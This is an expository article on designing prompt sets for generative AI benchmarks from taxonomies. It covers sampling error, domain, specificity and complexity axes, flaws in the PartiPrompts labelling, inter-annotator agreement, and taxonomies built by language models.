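# Building prompt sets for generative benchmarks from a taxonomy: domain, difficulty, specificity, complexity, coverage and balance

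## Why a prompt set is a sample

A generative benchmark is a standard test for AI systems that produce open-ended output, such as an essay, a program or a picture. The system receives a prompt, a request such as "a dog asleep on a red sofa", and returns an output. A scoring rule turns the output into a number, either by comparing it with a stored answer or by using ratings from people or a judge model (a language model that labels prompts or scores outputs). The total score, which rankings use, combines the numbers from all the prompts, usually by averaging them. The prompt set is the finite list of requests the benchmark uses to score every system.

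Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 18 image generators in *Qwen-Image-Bench* with 1,000 prompts, each in a Chinese and an English version. They trained a judge model on gradings by 80 professionals from art academies, used it to score every picture on 56 points, and combined those scores step by step into one total. GPT Image 2 had the highest total on the English prompts, 65.2. Most people who read that number want to know how the system will handle the next thing they ask for, which is almost certainly not among the 1,000 prompts.

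Nobody can close that gap by testing every possible request. Just 100 adjectives, 1,000 nouns and 20 spatial relations make 200 billion image prompts of the form "a red cup behind a wooden chair". People also keep finding new uses, which add more requests. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to list what people might want from a language model. They started from the topics of a large computational linguistics conference, then noticed that commercial users were already doing things the field had never studied. They concluded that nobody will be able to think of every task before the technology that makes people think of those tasks exists.

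So the prompt set is a sample, and the usual questions about samples apply to it. Write $s(p)$ for the score a system can expect on prompt $p$, and $\pi(p)$ for the share of that prompt among all the requests that matter. The quantity of interest is

$$\mu = \sum_p \pi(p)\, s(p),$$

where the sum runs over every possible request. The benchmark reports a plain average over the $n$ prompts it happens to contain. That average can miss $\mu$ by chance. With 486 prompts drawn at random, pass-or-fail scoring and a pass rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way, and it shrinks with the square root of $n$. The average can also miss because of how the designers picked the prompts. If their method favours requests that systems find easy, the score comes out too high, and adding more prompts by the same method will not help.

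*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because they must account for the selection of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

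### Task space, axes and cells

The *task space* is the set of all requests about which the designers want to draw a conclusion from the score. They cannot list it, but they can divide it. A *taxonomy* is a scheme that sorts prompts into categories along one or more axes, and an *axis* is one respect in which it sorts them, such as subject matter. A *cell* is one combination of a category or level from every axis. (Statisticians call it a stratum.)

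An invented benchmark for image generators will serve as the running example. It has four axes:

- **Domain** is the subject matter of the prompt. There are six domains: people, animals, buildings, food, written signs and abstract ideas.
- **Specificity** is how far the prompt narrows the range of acceptable outputs.
- **Complexity** is how many requirements, and relations among them, an output must satisfy together.
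- **Difficulty** is how likely a given group of systems or people is to fail on the prompt.

The last three axes have three levels each, so there are 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 cells. The budget is 486 prompts, or three per cell if divided equally. Here are three of the cells with a prompt in each.

| Domain | Specificity | Complexity | Difficulty | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | low | low | low | A dog |
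| Buildings | high | low | medium | The Eiffel Tower from directly below |
| People | low | high | high | Six people in a circle, each handing a different object to the person on their left |

The Eiffel Tower prompt has very few requirements, yet few pictures would satisfy it. The prompt for the circle of people leaves the faces, objects and place open, but a single picture must show six separate hand-overs correctly. The difficulty entries are guesses until someone runs the prompts on real systems.

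### Trees and grids

The running example is a grid with independent axes, so any level of one can be combined with any level of the others. Many benchmarks instead use a hierarchy, a tree in which each category has one parent. Li and colleagues divide image quality into five pillars, then 23 sub-capabilities, then 56 facets. Their tree classifies the criteria the judge model uses to grade an image, not the prompts, each of which targets at least three facets. Having a single parent keeps the arithmetic simple because each low-level score contributes to the total through only one path.

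A grid is better than a tree for finding out why a system fails. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that research a question in depth, labels each task separately for breadth (how many topics it brings together) and depth (how many reasoning steps depend on earlier ones). A user can then check which gives an agent more trouble. A tree with a single branch for "complex" tasks would mix the two.

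Grids grow quickly, though. A new leaf on a tree adds one category, whereas a seventh domain in the running example would add 27 cells. A fifth axis with three levels would bring the total to 486 cells, and the planned number of prompts would then allow only one per cell.

Some combinations also make little sense. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) crosses three difficulty levels with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. It pairs remembering only with easy questions. The finished benchmark keeps four combinations, all hard, because easy and medium problems did not separate the models well enough in preliminary experiments. This is a sensible way to rank strong models, but the resulting score is evidence only about performance on hard questions.

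Designers can also combine the two forms. *DSH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether image generators can reproduce a given subject, arranges its subjects in a three-tier tree and adds three difficulty levels as a separate axis. The domain axis of the running example could also become a tree, with birds under animals and owls under birds, while the other axes stay the same.

### Content validity and the ways of picking prompts

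In psychological testing, a tester establishes *content validity* by showing that the test items are "a sample of a universe in which ..." (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*). The tester usually defines that universe first and then samples it systematically. The term has since taken on other meanings. Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity*, counted six notions that specialists attach to it, including the clarity of the domain's definition and the technical quality of the items. The sampling sense is the one that matters for prompt sets. Cronbach and Meehl call it essential that people accept the universe as a definition of what the test measures. Careful sampling within the six domains will not persuade someone who doubts that they add up to "image generation".

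Benchmark designers pick their items in several ways, and only some of these ways fit that definition. Most of the examples below come from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks.

*Random sampling* means defining a task space and drawing from it at random. One benchmark on rewriting prose in an academic style randomly sampled its informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. A random draw tends to miss rare requests. If a cell makes up one request in a thousand, a random draw of 486 prompts will miss it about 61% of the time.

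*Stratified sampling* deals with this by drawing a set number of prompts from each cell. *DynEval* (2026) used a similar method to select 500,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million prompts for image generators. It scored each prompt's complexity with a formula, divided the prompts into three tiers by score, and sampled for variety within each tier, making sure to cover all 42 of its subject subcategories.

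In *targeted sampling*, the designers also define a task space, but they choose the items deliberately. For example, one benchmark gathered news sources with differing opinions to test how well models combine them. *Criterion sampling* keeps whatever passes a stated rule. One literature-search benchmark, for instance, draws its questions from a filtered set of recent machine-learning articles. *Convenience sampling* takes what is already at hand, typically an old exam or someone else's dataset.

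The error calculation given earlier assumes that requests were chosen at random, so it holds for random sampling and, with an adjustment for the cells, for stratified sampling. It doesn't hold for the other methods, because the probability of choosing any given request is unknown. If a person or a language model writes three prompts for each of the 162 cells in a taxonomy-based benchmark, the result is strictly a targeted sample, because it has the quotas of a stratified sample but no random draw within the cells.

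### What 445 benchmarks do

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 articles and kept 445. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark, including how its authors had chosen the items.

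| Kind of sampling | Benchmarks using it at all | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because many benchmarks mix methods. The 39.3% combines the 12.3% that relied on convenience sampling alone with the 27.0% that used it in part; elsewhere the paper cites only the 27.0%. It also describes the 17.1% in one place as random sampling and in another as "random or stratified", so it has no separate figure for stratified sampling. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because most articles had one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people coded (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper,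 and it covers language models, not image generators. Still, the gap between 17% and 55% is too wide for inconsistent coding to explain, and it seems safe to conclude that most designers choose their items by judgement or availability.

The review's example of what can go wrong is the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. It forbids calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand. A good score on a benchmark that reuses these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which the reviewers describe as a weak point of language models. Sorting the questions by topic and difficulty would not reveal this slant, because neither axis measures the size of the numbers.

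Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and they argue that a small, well-designed set can support better conclusions than a large one, with less computation. They warn against adding synthetic examples to a benchmark without considering whether the items are representative. In the review, 47.5% of the benchmarks add synthetic examples. Bean and colleagues also suggest including the same question in several phrasings, which human exams rarely do, because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

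### Where the method came from

Educators and software testers were dividing what a test should cover into categories before anyone was benchmarking generative language models. ASCD's *Mapping the Road to Proficiency* traces the "table of specifications", a chart of the knowledge and abilities that students must master, to the work of Ralph Tyler in 1949 and of Benjamin Bloom and colleagues in 1971. Medical examiners still use such charts. For example, the kidney-medicine test in *Development, administration, and validity evidence of a subspecialty preparatory test toward licensure* crosses seven content domains with Bloom's levels. In software testing, *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) splits each property of a program's input into a few choices and combines them. For a simple text-search command, seven properties gave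 1,944 combinations. Removing the contradictory ones left 678, and testing error conditions and unusual cases only once reduced the number to 125 and then 40.

The software method assumes that inputs from the same class trigger similar behaviour, so one test per class is enough (Labiche, 2026, *Automated Tool Support for Category-Partition Testing*). In a generative system, inputs from the same class can trigger different behaviour, so each cell needs several prompts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the grid to language processing with CheckList, a table of linguistic capabilities against types of test, in which each cell can hold many examples. A commercial program for detecting sentiment failed 76.4% of one set of simple negation tests. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. Two years later, Liang and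 colleagues built HELM from combinations of task, domain and language. They wrote down the taxonomy before choosing 16 core combinations, so readers can see what they skipped, including every language except English.

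## Choosing the subject categories

### Domain and its neighbours

A prompt's domain is its subject matter or field of activity. People often confuse it with four other properties of the request. *Task type* is the kind of work the user asks for, such as explaining or translating. *Output format* is the form the answer must take. *Skill* is an ability the system needs to succeed, and *user purpose* is what the user wants the output for.

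One way to separate the five properties is to alter a request, such as "Explain atrial fibrillation as a limerick", and see which ones change. (Atrial fibrillation is a heart condition that makes the heartbeat irregular.)

| Property | In this request | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Medicine | Asking about mortgages instead |
| Task type | Explanation | Asking for a joke about the condition |
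| Output format | Limerick | Asking for a one-page leaflet |
| Skill | Medical knowledge, rhyme, metre | Any of the three changes above |
| User purpose | Unstated | Nothing in the wording: a nurse might want it for a patient, a student for revision |

The domain of a request for a limerick about the heart is medicine, because the limerick is only the format. The domain would be poetry if the request were to explain how limericks became popular. Designers can check the domain by asking which expert could find a mistake in the content, which in this case is a cardiologist, since a poet could only criticize the form. This check is less useful for a limerick about nothing in particular, and there the designers have to decide whether "domain" means subject matter or field of activity. If a taxonomy's domain axis includes both "medicine", a subject, and "light verse", a field of activity, two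 careful people will have good reasons to file the same prompt differently.

Confusing a skill with an answer format can lead to the wrong diagnosis. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) further trained a language model, and its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 47%. This looked like a loss of reasoning ability. But when they examined the failures by required answer format, they found that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. An error in the training set-up had removed the training signal for when to stop. Restoring it raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, with no change to the training data.

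Li, Yuan and Xu sort test items along four axes: the information the model works from, the task type, the operations needed to reach the answer, and the form of the output. *PromptPrism* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a single prompt into the instruction, the reference material, the user's question and the constraints on the output, such as word limits, format and tone. Neither scheme has an axis for subject matter. A poem about a heart condition and one about mortgages would get nearly the same labels in both, so designers who want to know whether a system is weaker in medicine than in finance still need a domain axis.

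### Where the categories come from

Designers can ask experts for a list of categories, use an official one, group the requests that users have sent, collect failures, or reuse what earlier benchmarks tested. Each source tends to leave out something different.

For Qwen-Image-Bench, introduced in the previous section, Li and colleagues relied on professional artists, who helped them divide image quality according to the stages of an artist's work: finding an idea, styling it and refining it. For the part of the benchmark on real-world accuracy and creative work, artists and designers also used real commissions and cases to define 17 application domains. Such experts know about requirements that a researcher would overlook, but their knowledge comes from their own work. Li and colleagues tie their prompts to situations that users pay for, which is reasonable for a professional tool but leaves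 little room for pictures people make for fun. They made half of the prompts short, with novices in mind, but this changes the wording more than the subjects.

Their lowest level also mixes subjects with skills. Even the best of the 18 models scored below 44 on four of the 56 facets, among them "Animals" and "Contact Interaction". Animals are a subject, while showing contact between things correctly is a skill that a generator also needs for people, food and furniture. A picture of a dog biting a stick would test both.

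Official classifications come with written definitions, fixed codes and often a long record of settled disputes, but they were made for other purposes. The US government's Standard Occupational Classification covers work done for pay or profit, so a parent's request for a bedtime story has no obvious place in it. The Dewey Decimal system for libraries gives most of its religion numbers to Christianity, because it grew out of nineteenth-century American library collections. Giving each Dewey number an equal share of prompts will reproduce that emphasis.

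User logs are closer to what people want from a generative system. There are two common ways to turn them into categories with a language model, and *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares a method of each kind. In TnT-LLM, a language model summarises every item, proposes categories, and then repeatedly updates and reviews them. Its developers used it on conversations to find out what users wanted. CLIMB converts items to numerical vectors, clusters nearby vectors, and has language models name the clusters and arrange them in a hierarchy. Its developers used it on job advertisements.

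Logs only record existing users asking for things they think the product can do. Users who tried to get readable text into a picture in 2022 and gave up would barely appear in a log from 2023. Rare subjects are another difficulty. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) extracted 31,537 distinct visual entities, such as characters and landmarks, from requests to image generators, and 93.1% of them appeared in only one prompt. An entity that occurs once can't form its own cluster, so the designers must put it in a broader group and decide how broad that group should be.

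Wang and colleagues analysed 20,840 prompts from a commercial image platform, mainly to find failures, and identified twelve recurring kinds, including recent events, fictional characters, regional culture, historical facts and typography. They classified subject matter separately, into 22 domains. Leading open image generators scored only 21 to 28 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark. Failures were about equally severe across the combinations of failure type and domain, so sorting by subject alone would not have revealed the cause. The similar severity may partly reflect how the prompts were built, since a language model first chose the missing knowledge and the prompt was then based on it.

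Categories drawn from a system's failures are useful for repairing it but describe it poorly, because they leave out whatever it already did well. A later version could get worse at ordinary requests without any change in the score. The categories also become outdated. Wang and colleagues themselves argue that knowledge boundaries differ between generators and move as the generators improve.

Existing benchmarks are the easiest source to use. Li, Yuan and Xu applied their four axes to sixteen of them, which lets an engineer compare similar items in different benchmarks. But developers commonly run these sixteen tests while training language models, and such tests tend to have answers that a program can check. The paper lists the output forms as multiple-choice options, short entities, numbers and executable code. If designers built a taxonomy for a writing benchmark from that collection,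 it could easily lack a category for letters of condolence.

### Alternating between theory and data

Since experts and logs miss different things, it makes sense to use one to correct the other. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann set out a procedure for this in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (2013). They define a taxonomy as a set of axes, each with at least two categories, such that every object belongs to exactly one category on each axis. In symbols,

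$$T = \{D_1, \dots, D_n\}, \qquad D_i = \{C_{i1}, \dots, C_{ik_i}\}, \quad k_i \ge 2,$$

where $D_i$ is an axis and $C_{ij}$ is one of its categories. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose a *meta-characteristic*, the one property from which all the categories must follow. It depends on who will use the taxonomy and for what. For the domain axis of the running example it could be "the main thing the picture should show", which rules out categories such as "oil painting".
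2. Write down the conditions for stopping.
3. Choose a direction for the next round. Starting from theory suits designers who know the field well but have few examples, and starting from data suits those with many examples and little theory.
4. In a data-first round, take a sample of prompts, look for features that some share and others lack, and group those features into axes.
5. In a theory-first round, propose the axes and categories, then look for real prompts that belong in each.
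6. Check the stopping conditions. If any of them fails, return to step 3 and choose a direction again.

For the running example, a theory-first round might propose people, animals and objects. The designers then look at real prompts and find that "objects" covers a cathedral, a bowl of soup and a shop sign, which models get wrong for different reasons, while "justice" fits nowhere. In a data-first round, they split objects into buildings, food and written signs, and add abstract ideas. A new sample then includes "a train at sunset", which fits none of the six domains. The designers can add a seventh domain, which adds another 27 cells, or state that vehicles and landscapes lie outside the task space. Either choice is defensible, but forcing the train into "buildings" is not.

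Nickerson and colleagues give eight objective stopping conditions. The designers must have examined all the objects or a representative sample of them, and every category must contain at least one object. During the last round, they must not have added any axis or category, or merged or split any axis, category or object. Each axis, each category within an axis, and each cell must be unique. The five subjective conditions are that the taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

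The objective conditions are easy to check but weaker than they look. For instance, the conditions about the last round show only that the categories have stopped changing. If every round uses prompts from the same group of professional illustrators, the categories will quickly stop changing and still have no place for what schoolchildren ask for. Only the condition that the sample be "representative" guards against this. The conditions also don't require two people to sort the same prompts and compare results. The rule of one category per axis is awkward for requests, because "a dog beside a sign that reads No Dogs" belongs under both animals and written signs.

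### PartiPrompts and the single label

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's image generator Parti and PartiPrompts, an early and influential image benchmark of about 1,600 English prompts. Each prompt has one of 12 categories, such as Animals or Vehicles, and one of 11 challenge types, such as Quantity or Perspective. For example, "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labeled Animals and Quantity.

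The two separate labels in PartiPrompts were an improvement at the time because they let a researcher check whether a generator had trouble with animals or with counting. DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts that another Google team developed in the same period, had a single list of eleven labels. The list included both "Counting" and "DALL-E", the name of a rival system whose prompts DrawBench borrowed.

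Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many prompts fit several categories. They chose one primary label by hand to keep the analysis simple, and they describe three rules of priority:

- A prompt with a proper noun usually goes to World Knowledge, so "a painting of street in Paris" goes there and not to Arts.
- A category with few prompts takes precedence over one with many.
- People always wins, so that researchers working on fairness can easily include or exclude prompts with people in them.

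The rules for assigning a category can conflict. One prompt asks for a raccoon in formal clothes, holding a cane and a garbage bag, painted in the style of Vincent van Gogh. The proper noun would put it in World Knowledge and the raccoon would put it in Animals, but it is labeled Arts because that category had fewer prompts.

The 12 categories and 11 challenge types make 132 combinations. Hugging Face's *sdxl-1.0*, a dataset of pictures generated from PartiPrompts, has 1,632 rows, an average of about 12 prompts per combination, but the prompts are not evenly spread. The table counts 200 of the prompts, rows 1 to 100 and 201 to 300 of the copy on Hugging Face's *parti prompts* page. These rows contain only two of the 11 challenge types, Basic and Complex, and may not include every prompt of either type.

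| Category | Basic | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 45 | 0 |
| Animals | 21 | 2 |
| Artifacts | 30 | 0 |
| Arts | 1 | 12 |
| Food & Beverage | 7 | 0 |
| Illustrations | 7 | 5 |
| Indoor Scenes | 1 | 0 |
| Outdoor Scenes | 14 | 1 |
| People | 15 | 0 |
| Produce & Plants | 5 | 0 |
| Vehicles | 9 | 4 |
| World Knowledge | 17 | 4 |
| Total | 172 | 28 |

Other rows may fill some of the zeros, but three templates account for 19 of the 28 complex prompts. Ten of the 12 complex Arts prompts describe the same raccoon with a garbage bag in different styles, and two of those ten differ only in spelling "tophat" as one word or two. All four complex Vehicles prompts show the inside of a subway train with animals on the seats, one of them reading a newspaper. The five complex Illustrations prompts are all sets of emoji. A generator that cannot draw the raccoon will therefore seem bad at complex art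 in general.

The single label also hides what a prompt has in common with prompts in other categories. The subway train prompts include frogs, lobsters, raccoons and red pandas, but none of them counts towards Animals. Elsewhere in the Hugging Face file, "A van parked on grass" is under Vehicles and "A shiny VW van parked on grass." is under World Knowledge. If a generator draws vans badly, its failures on these two prompts count towards different categories, and neither category score shows that vans are the problem.

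Some labels follow no evident rule. "An orange" and "a walnut" are in Produce & Plants, but "a green pepper" is in Food & Beverage. The International Space Station is labeled World Knowledge, while the planet Jupiter is labeled an Outdoor Scene. A prompt about "a solitary figure" on a cobbled street is in Arts, although People should always take priority over other categories, so removing the People category would not have removed every person. The challenge labels have similar problems. "42" and "infinity" are labeled Basic, but the file's note on "42" reads "Simple numbers but challenging". Basic seems to describe the length of these prompts better than how hard they are to draw.

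The trouble comes partly from mixing different kinds of category. Animals, Vehicles and People are subjects, while Illustrations and Arts are closer to output formats, and World Knowledge is closer to a skill. A drawing of a famous horse fits all three kinds, and careful labelling cannot make it belong to only one.

### Giving a prompt several labels

Designers can instead record every category that applies to a prompt. Each prompt in Qwen-Image-Bench has a written note that lists the facets it targets and explains how it brings in each one. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 5.2 "knowledge gaps" per prompt, and about 90% of the prompts had three or more. Their count includes the visual references and facts a generator probably lacks, as well as the failure types involved. A single label would leave out most of what the designers know about prompts like these.

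A prompt with several category labels needs a separate score for each. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog and a sign, and the generator draws the dog correctly but misspells the sign. A single pass-or-fail mark for the picture would lower the score for animals as well as signs, even though the dog was correct. Li and colleagues avoid this by scoring the facets separately, but the judge must then tell them apart, which is much harder than judging the picture as a whole.

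Multiple labels also complicate the grid. If a prompt in the running example could belong to any combination of the six domains, there would be 63 combinations, and the grid would grow from 162 cells to 1,701. The budget of 486 prompts could not fill a third of them. A workable compromise is to give each prompt one primary domain, which determines its cell, and any number of secondary labels, used only in analysing results. The designers would put the prompt about the dog and the sign in the cell they wrote it for, and could still find every prompt that calls for written text.

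### Labelling errors and agreement

Labelling errors make categories look more alike than they are. Suppose a generator passes 80% of animal prompts and 40% of sign prompts. If one in five of the prompts under each label belongs under the other, the measured pass rates are 72% and 48%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. The average over all the prompts stays the same, so it can't be used to detect the errors.

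The usual way to look for such errors is to have two people label the same prompts independently. The share on which they agree, $p_o$, flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both people used each label as often as they did but assigned the labels at random. Say they agree on 80 prompts out of 100. If both used the six domains equally often, $p_e$ is 1/6 and kappa is 0.76. If both put 80% of the prompts under people and spread the rest evenly, $p_e$ is 0.65 and kappa is only 0.43, because two people who nearly always choose "people" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea, handles more than two annotators and tolerates missing labels. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of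 at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions down to 0.667.

A single agreement figure for the whole taxonomy can hide one pair of categories that people often confuse. Counting how often one person chose the first category and the other chose the second, for every pair, is more useful. If most of the disagreement is between Food & Beverage and Produce & Plants, the designers can merge them or define the boundary more clearly. High agreement doesn't make the labels informative, either. Two people who followed the PartiPrompts rules strictly would agree that the Volkswagen belongs to World Knowledge, but the link to the other van would still be missing. The dataset's Hugging Face page has an empty section on the annotation process and gives no agreement figure.

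The average score for a catch-all category such as "Other" has no clear interpretation, because the category can mix meaningless prompts, rare ones, and ones for which the designers forgot to make a category. Some researchers judge a taxonomy by how few items end up in "Other". Nakashima and colleagues treat it as an ordinary category, pointing out that real collections contain noise and that "Other" may be the right label for it. World Knowledge in PartiPrompts is a less obvious catch-all, because any prompt with a proper noun can qualify, whether it is about a highway, a doll or a bay in Vietnam.

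A large remainder can also be useful. Kargupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxoAdapt*, count the items that belong to a category but to none of its subcategories. If $P_n$ is the set of items in category $n$ and $P_{n,1}, \dots, P_{n,k}$ are the sets in its subcategories, the count is

$$\tilde\rho(n) = \Big|\, P_n \setminus \bigcup_{j=1}^{k} P_{n,j} \Big|.$$

Their program adds new subcategories beside the existing ones when the number of items that fit none of them passes a threshold. When too many items collect in a category with no subcategories, the program divides that category. In the running example, it would add a seventh domain once enough trains and sunsets fit none of the six. The user chooses the threshold, and a low one will produce categories for short-lived trends.

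### Taxonomies built by language models

Kargupta and colleagues developed TaxoAdapt because a language model that writes a taxonomy from memory tends to list topics that were common in its training data. In language processing research, for example, such a list will include text classification but may lack a training method that became important recently. TaxoAdapt starts from the model's list, then has a language model sort real papers into it and adds categories where the papers accumulate. A category can have two parents, so scientific question answering can come under both question answering and scientific reasoning. TaxoAdapt also builds separate taxonomies for tasks, methods, datasets, evaluation methods and real-world domains, which avoids mixing different kinds of category as PartiPrompts does. Its taxonomies scored about 50% higher than those of the strongest competing method for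 coherence and 27% higher for keeping categories at a consistent level of detail. However, language models did the scoring, and they may well give higher scores to the sort of tidy hierarchy that another model writes.

The test by Nakashima and colleagues is more informative because it compares generated taxonomies with human ones. They collected seven software-engineering papers containing eight taxonomies made by experts, then had TnT-LLM and CLIMB build new ones from the same material, each with five language models. Software material mixes code, error reports and ordinary prose, so it is probably harder to sort than image prompts.

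| | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, as rated by language models | Comparable to the experts' taxonomies | Tended to be lower, especially on overlap |
| Share of expert categories with a close match | 0.874–0.898 | 0.770–0.854 |
| Agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.567–0.647 | 0.489–0.586 |

The ranges are across the five language models. The share of matched categories favors large taxonomies, because each extra category adds another chance of a match and carries no penalty. TnT-LLM did tend to produce overly complex taxonomies. CLIMB was 8 to 49 times cheaper and 15 to 40 times faster, and it came close to the experts on material where the right category was apparent from the wording. It did worse where sorting required a technical inference. Subject domains for image prompts are mostly apparent from the wording, so CLIMB may be good enough for them. Sorting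 prompts by the skill they demand is more like the sorting that required technical inference.

The agreement figures are the weak point, since all of them fall below 0.667 and agreement tended to drop further at the deeper levels of the hierarchy. The annotators were language models, which may share tendencies that people don't, so human agreement could be lower still. Taxonomies with less overlap between categories tended to get higher agreement, but the correlation was modest (0.31). It was stronger (0.46) for taxonomies whose structure resembled the experts' own.

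The reason to use language models anyway is that building a taxonomy by hand takes much longer. Nakashima and colleagues cite one team whose two taxonomies, covering 687 items, took 328 hours of work, whereas the automated methods took minutes to hours. A designer could let a model propose the categories and use the time saved to have two people label a hundred or so real prompts with them. If the two keep disagreeing about certain categories, those categories need to change before anyone writes 486 prompts to fit them.

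## Specificity and complexity

Two prompts in the same domain can differ greatly in specificity. Almost any picture of a flag satisfies "a flag", but only one design satisfies "the flag of Japan". Both prompts are simple, since a viewer can tell at a glance whether the picture is right. The table adds two more complex prompts about flags.

| | Accepts many outputs | Accepts few outputs |
|---|---|---|
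| **Few requirements** | A flag | The flag of Japan |
| **Many requirements** | Five invented flags in a row, each sharing exactly one colour with the next | The flags of Japan, Italy, Ghana and Brazil in a row from left to right, all the same size |

Specificity increases from left to right and complexity from top to bottom. The invented flags can have almost any pattern, but recolouring one in the middle of the row can break its link with both neighbours.

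### Length, ambiguity and detail

Word count does not reliably measure specificity or complexity. "Please draw me a flag, any flag you like, I really don't mind which" has 14 words and is as vague as "a flag". Longer prompts aren't always harder, either. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to expand short image prompts into descriptions of up to 110 words, then checked the pictures against the original short versions. All six generators tested both ways did better with the long prompts. The share of prompts that Flux.1-dev fully satisfied rose from 15.3% to 29.5%.

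An ambiguous prompt has more than one reading, and each reading may be very specific. "The flag of Georgia" could mean the flag of the country or of the US state, and each reading allows only one design. "A flag" is unspecific rather than ambiguous, because it has a single reading that allows thousands of designs.

Detail is the amount of description in a prompt, and some of it can be redundant. "The flag of Japan, white with a red disc in the centre" is more detailed than "the flag of Japan", but it adds no requirement, because every correct picture of that flag is already white with a red disc in the centre.

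### Specificity as a share of outputs

An exact definition of specificity needs a fixed set of plausible outputs, such as all the pictures people might want in a domain. Let $q(y)$ be the share of picture $y$ in that set, and let $R(x)$ be the pictures that satisfy prompt $x$. The prompt accepts the share

$$a(x) = \sum_{y \in R(x)} q(y),$$

and the smaller this share, the more specific the prompt. Suppose that 30% of the animal pictures people want show a dog, that 2% of those show it asleep on a sofa, and that the sofa is red in a fifth of the remainder. Then "a dog" accepts 30% of the pictures, while "a dog asleep on a red sofa" accepts 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.12%.

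Specificity and complexity are hard to separate because each requirement added to a prompt narrows the set of acceptable outputs. In *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a model extends a prompt over five rounds, adding one object, attribute or spatial relation each time. This raises complexity while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and as few as 20 such prompts produced rankings of generators similar to those from far larger benchmarks. But specificity rises too, so a falling score could result from either.

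The same problem affects the running example. By the plain share, the prompt for six people handing objects round a circle is very specific, because hardly any pictures of people show that, yet its specificity label is "low". This makes sense only if the designers compare the prompt with others of similar complexity. Among those it is fairly open, whereas a version that named every person and object would be labelled "high".

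Nobody can list all plausible pictures, but sorting prompts into three levels of specificity doesn't require much precision. For vague prompts, the designers can sample 1,000 pictures from the domain and count how many would be acceptable. For specific prompts, the count will usually be zero, so it is better to show people two prompts at a time and ask which allows a wider range of pictures. The designers can then rank the prompts within each complexity level and divide the ranking into thirds.

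### Complexity as a number of requirements

The complexity of a prompt is the number $k$ of separate requirements an output must satisfy, none of which follows from the others. The count depends on what the designers treat as one requirement. Kamath and colleagues count each object, attribute, relation and number above one, so "three pink pigs" has three requirements and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. A bicycle counts as one requirement, even though a picture of a bicycle with one wheel would be wrong. Counting the wheels separately would give a different $k$, so the designers need to write down their rule and apply it to every prompt.

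If a system meets each requirement with probability $p$, and meeting one has no effect on meeting another, it meets all of them with probability

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k.$$

(Here $p$ stands for a probability, not a prompt.) The table gives the result for a few values.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
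| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A system that gets 95% of single requirements right will therefore fail four out of ten prompts that have ten requirements, even if it has no particular weakness on complex prompts. Small differences between systems also grow as requirements are added. Systems with $p$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.97 are 2 points apart on prompts with one requirement and 14 points apart on prompts with ten.

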